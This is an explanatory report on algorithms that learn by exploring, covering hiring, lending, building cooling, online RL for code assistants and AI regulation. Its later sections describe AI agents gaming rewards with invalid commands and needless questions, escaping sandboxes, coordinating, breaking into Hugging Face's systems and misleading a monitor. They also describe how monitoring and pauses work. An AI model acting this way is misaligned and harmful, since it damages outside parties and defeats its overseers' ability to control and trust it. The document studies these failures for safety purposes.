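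Records from many judges can also show whether their decisions are consistent with their own aims. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Roughly, no fixed way of weighing detention against the risk of non-appearance would explain these judges' choices if their predictions were accurate. This suggests that they might benefit from better predictions, but it doesn't show that replacing them with a program would improve outcomes.

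Judges have a reason to be too strict, whatever their skill at prediction, because everyone can see the mistake when someone they release commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when they detain someone who would have caused no trouble. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright argues that this happened because a recommendation protects judges from blame if the decision turns out badly.

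A program can thus change which outcomes a court sees, even if judges make every decision. None of these studies involved deliberate exploration. The judges happened to differ, and researchers used those differences afterwards.

### Choosing whom to interview

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) ask what would happen if an employer explored on purpose. They used 88,666 job applications that a large US company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for positions in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

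The study compares two algorithms. One predicts the probability that an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and selects the applicants with the highest predictions. It adds the results to its data after every 100 applicants, but it is myopic. The other algorithm is a version of UCB, the confidence-bound method. It makes the same kind of prediction and then adds a bonus for applicants who differ from those in its data:

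score = predicted probability + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x lists the applicant's characteristics, x̄ is their average, and V measures how much variety the data contain. Suppose applicants differ in a single yes-or-no trait, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had it. An applicant with the trait then gets a bonus of 0.27, and one without it gets 0.014. If the firm interviews another 150 people with the trait, their bonus falls to about 0.13. The algorithm therefore favours unusual applicants until the firm has interviewed enough of them.

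Li and colleagues trained both algorithms on applicants from 2016 and 2017. They then had each algorithm select as many applicants from the later period as the recruiters had interviewed.

| | Recruiters | Without exploration | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of women among those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share who would be hired after an interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

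Nobody used either algorithm to invite applicants. The demographic figures are counts, because the company recorded these characteristics for everyone who disclosed them. But the 32% and 27% are estimates, since many of the applicants the algorithms selected never had an interview.

For these estimates, Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewees if recruiters seldom chose applicants like them. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants of some kind, each interviewee counts as 20 applicants. This works only if recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data. Otherwise, they may have picked the best of the 20, which would make the estimate too high.

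The assumption is fairly plausible here. Recruiters never met the applicants at this stage and saw little beyond what the data contain. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that doesn't show in the data, the applicants chosen by the strict ones should have been better, but they weren't.

Another check avoids the problem by using only applicants who were interviewed. It compares the non-exploring algorithm with a model that imitated the recruiters, in cases where the two disagreed. The company had hired 17% to 20% of the applicants that the algorithm rated higher, and 5% to 8% of those that the imitation model rated higher.

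These results are good evidence that the recruiters overlooked many suitable people. The size of the gain is less certain, because the company may not have had enough openings. The recruiters held 2,275 interviews in the later period, so hiring 27% of the people interviewed would mean about 610 hires instead of about 230. "Suitable" here means only that the company would hire the person and that the person would accept. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period have job performance ratings.

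### What the hiring study can't test

The study provides much less evidence on the value of exploration. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that would select 50 theatre graduates for interviews when recruiters had interviewed only five of them. The algorithm can learn from those five, but there are no outcomes for the other 45. The recruiters' past decisions therefore limit the algorithm's exploration as well as its evaluation.

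Over the 16 months, Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm was learning. Exploration showed a benefit only in a simulation, in which they gradually raised the quality of applicants from one group until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring algorithm detected the change sooner. The gap was largest for groups that the other algorithm seldom selected, because it had little data on their improvement.

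In the real data, exploration mainly changed who got an interview, and it lowered the hiring rate by an estimated five percentage points compared with the algorithm that didn't explore. No one yet knows whether a company would make up for this loss through better decisions later.

The effect on diversity depends partly on the algorithm's inputs. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. They also tried a quota that made the non-exploring algorithm match the mix of applicants within each batch of 100, and its estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%. The exploring algorithm doesn't have to match a set share in each batch, so it can select many people from a group when strong candidates apply and few when they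 don't.

An interview is a relatively safe way to explore, since it takes a few hours of staff time and the company can still reject the candidate. Learning from workers' performance on the job costs more. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026) compares policies that learn this way with more familiar ones. In one familiar policy, based on advice from the job site Indeed, the firm picks twice as many workers as it needs, employs half of them for 90 days and the other half for the next 90, and then keeps the best. The main comparison uses 250 computer-generated hiring problems, so it isn't evidence from a system in use either.

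### Lending to applicants near the cut-off

A lender explores by making loans, and bad loans lose money. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) therefore limits how far a lender or similar decision-maker explores. Its algorithm starts with a biased data set and accepts some people it would normally refuse, but only down to a bound below the usual standard.

To see why a bound helps, suppose a loan earns 20 if the borrower repays and loses 80 otherwise. The lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. If 78% of applicants just below the cut-off would repay, a trial loan to one of them loses 2 on average. Far below the cut-off, where perhaps 40% would repay, a trial loan loses 40 on average. Loans just below the cut-off are also more useful, because they show whether the lender should move it. If 85% of these borrowers repay, the lender can lower the cut-off and test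 the next group down. SafeOpt enlarges its safe set in much the same way.

The paper proves that bounded exploration can correct biased estimates of single-peaked distributions, and reports that exploring without a bound can lead to larger losses. A follow-up, *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025), lets the bound change as data accumulate and adds intermediate actions, which risk smaller losses but give less reliable information. For example, a lender might offer a loan of 20 instead of 100. This cuts its maximum loss to a fifth, but someone who repays 20 might not be able to repay 100. The follow-up tests its algorithm on synthetic and existing data, and no lender used the algorithm to issue loans.

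Some lenders have made such loans in practice. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila that made three-month loans to very small businesses at an annual interest rate of 60%. Researchers helped it build a scoring model that sorted applicants into creditworthy, uncreditworthy and marginal. The lender then approved marginal applicants at random, each with a probability set in advance.

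A random draw solves the selective-labels problem for these applicants. The approved ones differ from the refused ones only by chance, so their repayments show what the refused ones would have done, whatever the loan officers knew. The lender can also calculate its largest possible loss beforehand. If it approves each of 200 marginal applicants with a probability of one half, it makes about 100 loans and can lose no more than the money it lends. If 80 of the 100 repay, it can estimate the marginal group's repayment rate with a standard error of about four percentage points.

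A limit on the lender's loss doesn't protect the borrower, who may end up with a debt they can't pay. *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a trial with 1,618 applicants in Nigeria, in which a digital lender approved some people it would normally have refused. Three months later, approval had raised these borrowers' subjective well-being. This is reassuring about the average borrower over a short period, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few.

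### What a live test in a shop would require

None of these field studies tests deliberate overstocking in a real shop, but the lending trials show how such a test could work. The shop that normally orders 50 papers could order 100 on one day in ten, chosen at random. After 200 days, it would have about 20 complete records of demand. If demand is uniform between 0 and 100, the shop could use these records to estimate the best order with a standard error of about nine papers. In this example the test would also save money, because ordering 100 papers costs less on average than ordering 50.

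The draw matters because if the manager ordered 100 only on days that looked busy, the complete records would come from unusually good days, and the shop would overestimate its normal demand. The hiring study's estimate has the same weakness if recruiters know something that isn't in the data.

### Cooling buildings

Some systems already choose their own actions in daily operation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran at two sites with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. Energy savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as a university campus and the second as a mixed-use commercial building.

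The learner recommended settings such as target temperatures, and the existing controllers carried them out. Before each recommendation, the system discarded actions that might break the limits on comfort and safety. It usually picked the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally picked one because its prediction was uncertain. If no action was safe, it handed control back to the building's existing rules.

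This handover is a fallback action of the kind that Liaw and Plaut's theory requires. Buildings suit this approach because the old rules have run the equipment for a long time, so the operator knows they are acceptable. Many mistakes are also reversible, since a room that gets too warm can cool down again. Damage to a chiller would be harder to repair, which is a reason to filter out unsafe actions before the learner tries them.

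Mankowitz and colleagues mention learning from existing data as one difficulty. If the old controllers never tried a certain setting, the records can't show how much energy it would use.

The savings were measured in real buildings, so they are stronger evidence than simulated results. But they come from two sites, and the headline figures don't separate the effect of exploration from that of better predictions. The survey describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that the controller used it.

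### Code suggestions that users accept or reject

A learner deployed in a building makes a few decisions at a time. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has far more data. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Cursor says the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on these responses. In a simplified version, the model receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

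0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Otherwise, its fallback action is to stay silent, which produces no feedback because users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see.

A fixed cut-off would give Cursor the same problem as the strict lender. Cursor cites a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a separate model to score each suggestion and hid those scoring below 15%. If that filter wrongly gave low scores to some kind of suggestion, users would never see those suggestions, so their responses could not reveal the error. Cursor's method instead lets the model choose partly at random. If the model shows a certain kind of suggestion 1% of the time and has 10,000 chances a day to show it, the company still collects about 100 responses daily. That number falls as training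 pushes the probability towards zero.

The training method also needs users' responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions. Releasing a version and collecting data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

These are Cursor's own figures, and the post gives no error ranges or explanation of how the company made the comparison. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, and the improvement came almost entirely from fewer unwanted suggestions. With an earlier acceptance rate of 25%, for example, the number of rejected suggestions would fall by about 28%.

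Acceptance is only a rough measure of quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source project, modelled on Cursor's method, that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press the key to accept within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone is therefore counted as rejecting the suggestion. An accepted suggestion may also contain an error that is only noticed later. GitHub reports that it has also used reinforcement learning and repeated model updates for its edit suggestions.

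### When the learner can avoid feedback

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the company can release a new version about every five hours. It first tests each version and doesn't release it if performance has clearly got worse. This is a kind of baseline check, although it can catch only the problems that the tests cover.

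The company compared versions by giving them to different users. It reported that the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a key press. But both improvements are small, and the post gives no error ranges for them.

The two failures that Jackson and colleagues report are more informative. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures no longer counted against it. A shop that discards data from days when it sold out underestimates demand for a similar reason, but Composer's case was worse because its own actions could determine which failures were discarded. Cursor solved the problem by counting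 invalid commands as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −2 and a question scores 0. A model that gets 60% of its edits right averages −0.2 per edit, so it scores higher by asking every time. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward made the model stop asking. Cursor's monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was falling, and Cursor changed the reward.

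A fallback action with no penalty can therefore make a learner look safe even as the learner stops doing its job. The learner also loses feedback that could improve it, because asking a question doesn't show whether the edit would have worked. But if Cursor had penalised questions too heavily, its model would have made more of the risky edits.

Users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, typically. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before a user looks at the result. Each response would then cover a finished piece of work and give more information about its quality, but an agent could make many harmful changes before anyone notices the first.

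## Rules and incident reports on AI systems that learn by acting

Cursor can release a new version of its model every five hours without a regulator's approval. Makers of medical devices have less freedom to release updates, and from late 2027 companies whose AI systems the European Union classes as high-risk will also have less.

### Learning after release under EU law

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, but not code completion. AI with a safety function in regulated products such as machinery also counts as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

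Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act's term for this is "feedback loop." A lending program that learns only from the loans it approves can create such a loop because it has no repayment records for the applicants it refuses.

Article 15 does not explicitly permit or forbid exploration. Random trial loans to marginal applicants might well count as a way to mitigate the loop, since they supply the missing records. But the article sets no numerical limit on the losses from such trials, and a provider can avoid the duty to mitigate the loop by selling a system that doesn't learn after release.

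Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes to a learning system don't count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

Suppose a provider documents that its program may move the approval cut-off between 600 and 650 points and may approve 5% of applicants just below it at random. The program can then explore within those limits without a new assessment. If the data support a cut-off of 580, adopting it would depart from the plan and may require a new assessment. SafeOpt enlarges its safe set whenever the data justify it, whereas this program could widen its range only if the provider had also documented the rule for doing so. Providers of lending and hiring systems generally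 carry out the assessment themselves, so a new one needn't involve an outside body.

Most of these requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the amended dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the requirements apply, assessors have little to check in a conformity assessment.

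### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device's software normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

The FDA finalised its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in December 2024. It recommends that a change control plan describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will retrain and test the software, and assess the risks. The software may make the changes automatically, but the device must keep its intended use. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new authorisation.

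For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes. This acceptance test resembles a baseline check, but it applies to the finished version and doesn't limit harm during data collection. The stroke program hardly needs such a limit, because doctors usually find out who had a stroke whatever the program outputs.

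A program that sets drug doses sees only the effect of the dose it chose, so it would have to vary doses to learn. The guidance allows manufacturers to make planned updates, but it doesn't give them general permission to experiment on patients. Varying treatment to gather evidence would probably count as a clinical study, which has its own rules on ethical review and consent.

### When training runs reach real systems

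The AI Act largely exempts research and development before release. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development, but it does not list the actions a model may try during training. For now, developers set most of the detailed limits themselves.

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. When the model can run code, each attempt consists of commands run on a real computer. Developers therefore use sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to contain the effects.

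This isolation failed at OpenAI in May 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in which agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service. On 26 May, one of them gained internet access that the company hadn't meant to allow. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July.

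The worst known harm came later, in July, when agents undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test tasks. The agents ran mainly on a model from those training runs. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, 55 days after the first unintended internet access. The break-in happened during evaluation, not training, but OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one of the earlier runs, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

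The test also contained tasks that may have had no permitted solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%) before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Such tasks are especially risky in training because, if every permitted attempt scores zero, training can reward only cheating.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports similar problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after finding signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. It later deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems, and no comparison model misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence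 that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. It doesn't establish what caused the real incidents, and Anthropic doesn't regard cheating as the only cause.

### What the developers paused and resumed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. This conclusion and the Hugging Face incident led to the August pause, which OpenAI describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused again on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports how that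 pause ended.

| Developer and date | What it paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its main training environments, for about a month | It flagged over 10% of environments and restored them once fixed |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still on hold |
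| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | They resumed under new conditions for testers |
| OpenAI, July | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | It restored them case by case, with many Astra runs still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | The largest run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead |
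| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Arguing for safety before a run

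On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that this documentation should ideally become a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

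卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a proposed procedure in which someone from another team writes a dissenting report and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the safety case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

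The technical proposals include fixing tasks that reward cheating and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model. Everyone with a veto works for the developer, so the procedure guards better against mistakes than against company-wide commercial pressure.

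By November, OpenAI had added a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a model needs this service's permission before it produces output. If the service breaks down, frontier research models stop. The system therefore has a fallback action that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

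On 1 December, InfoCom reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed a broader rule requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

### Isolation, safe sets and monitoring

A sandbox lets a model try almost anything and limits where the effects can spread. Developers therefore don't have to predict which commands are harmful, whereas SafeOpt must certify an action as safe before taking it. But safety then depends entirely on the sandbox containing those effects. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

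Isolation also limits what the training data cover. A model trained without access to the live internet produces no data on how it behaves there, just as a shop that never orders more than 50 newspapers can't observe demand above 50. OpenAI widens access in stages, from research to internal use to public release, with a safety review before each. This resembles expanding a safe set, except that people judge the evidence for each step and no theorem bounds the probability of error.

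Monitoring can work before or after an action. Anthropic's new classifier for cybersecurity tests blocks suspicious commands before they run. OpenAI's August system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after the first detection.

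How fast monitoring needs to be depends on how quickly harm follows. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its newer monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had already studied this incident to improve its monitoring, so the replay is only weak evidence that the system would catch new kinds of failure. In September, the system flagged the unintended internet access within 15 minutes, but the model was already online by then.

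Monitoring during training may also favour cheating attempts that the monitor misses, if blocked attempts lose reward. If a monitor detects 90 of 100 cheating attempts, penalising those 90 makes detectable cheating rarer but leaves the other ten rewarded. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier.

### Assumptions that the incidents call into question

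The safe-set theorems assume that the learner chooses from a known range of actions and that someone can judge the safety of each action separately. A model that writes code can combine permitted steps in ways nobody had considered. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model in internal use took steps that each looked acceptable, but the whole sequence would not have been approved. The company paused access and began monitoring entire sequences. ACTSAFE comes closer to addressing this problem because it certifies whole policies, but it relies on a model that can predict their results.

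Many calculations also treat failures as independent. Suppose 1,000 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. On average, one of them does. If the first to succeed can tell all the others, the chance that at least one succeeds remains the same, at 63%, but then all 1,000 get out, so the average rises to 632. OpenAI's agents did share discoveries, including how to reach the internet.

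Safeguards can fail together too. Two layers that each miss one attack in 100 will both miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but they could both miss as many as one in 100 if the same thing defeats both. Anthropic found a shared cause of this kind when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. In one, a model called Mythos 5 repeatedly described its environment as simulated in its written reasoning, despite considerable evidence that it had reached the real internet. When Anthropic later ran a monitor on the record, the same reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

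That case also weakens the assumption that a learner can recognise when it should ask for help. When Anthropic edited the record to include clearer signs that the environment was real, the model generally continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Liaw and Plaut's theory requires a fallback action that is always available, and this test environment evidently didn't provide one.

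SafeOpt needs a safety measurement, even a noisy one, after every action. In these incidents, the developers sometimes went months without one. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says that an incident at Anthropic in April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research haven't verified this.

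Returning a learner to an earlier state doesn't necessarily undo the effects of its actions. Anthropic could discard three days of training and restart from a saved copy of the model, but this couldn't remove Mythos 5's malicious software from the 15 outside systems where it had been installed. To cover this case, Moldovan and Abbeel's definition would have to include those systems in the state that the learner must be able to restore.

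The incidents don't contradict the theorems, whose conclusions hold when their assumptions do. They also don't confirm the theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, because nobody has shown that these models are asymptotically optimal.

### Why the reports give no rate of failure

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run per 23,500 transcripts. A later search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed all four incidents and found no others as severe. The seven runs amount to about one per 69 million transcripts, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than in the first search.

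Neither figure is a failure rate, because the first search missed some runs with internet access and the second included many transcripts from settings where the same failure may have been impossible. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of runs in which a model had a real opportunity to cause such harm, and a reliable way to detect every case in which it did. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but there is no corresponding count of opportunities for that figure either.

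Simulated tests can measure how often a failure occurs across a known number of runs. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic built the scenario to reproduce a known failure and warns that the results may not carry over to real environments. Such tests also can't reveal undiscovered incidents. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent review.
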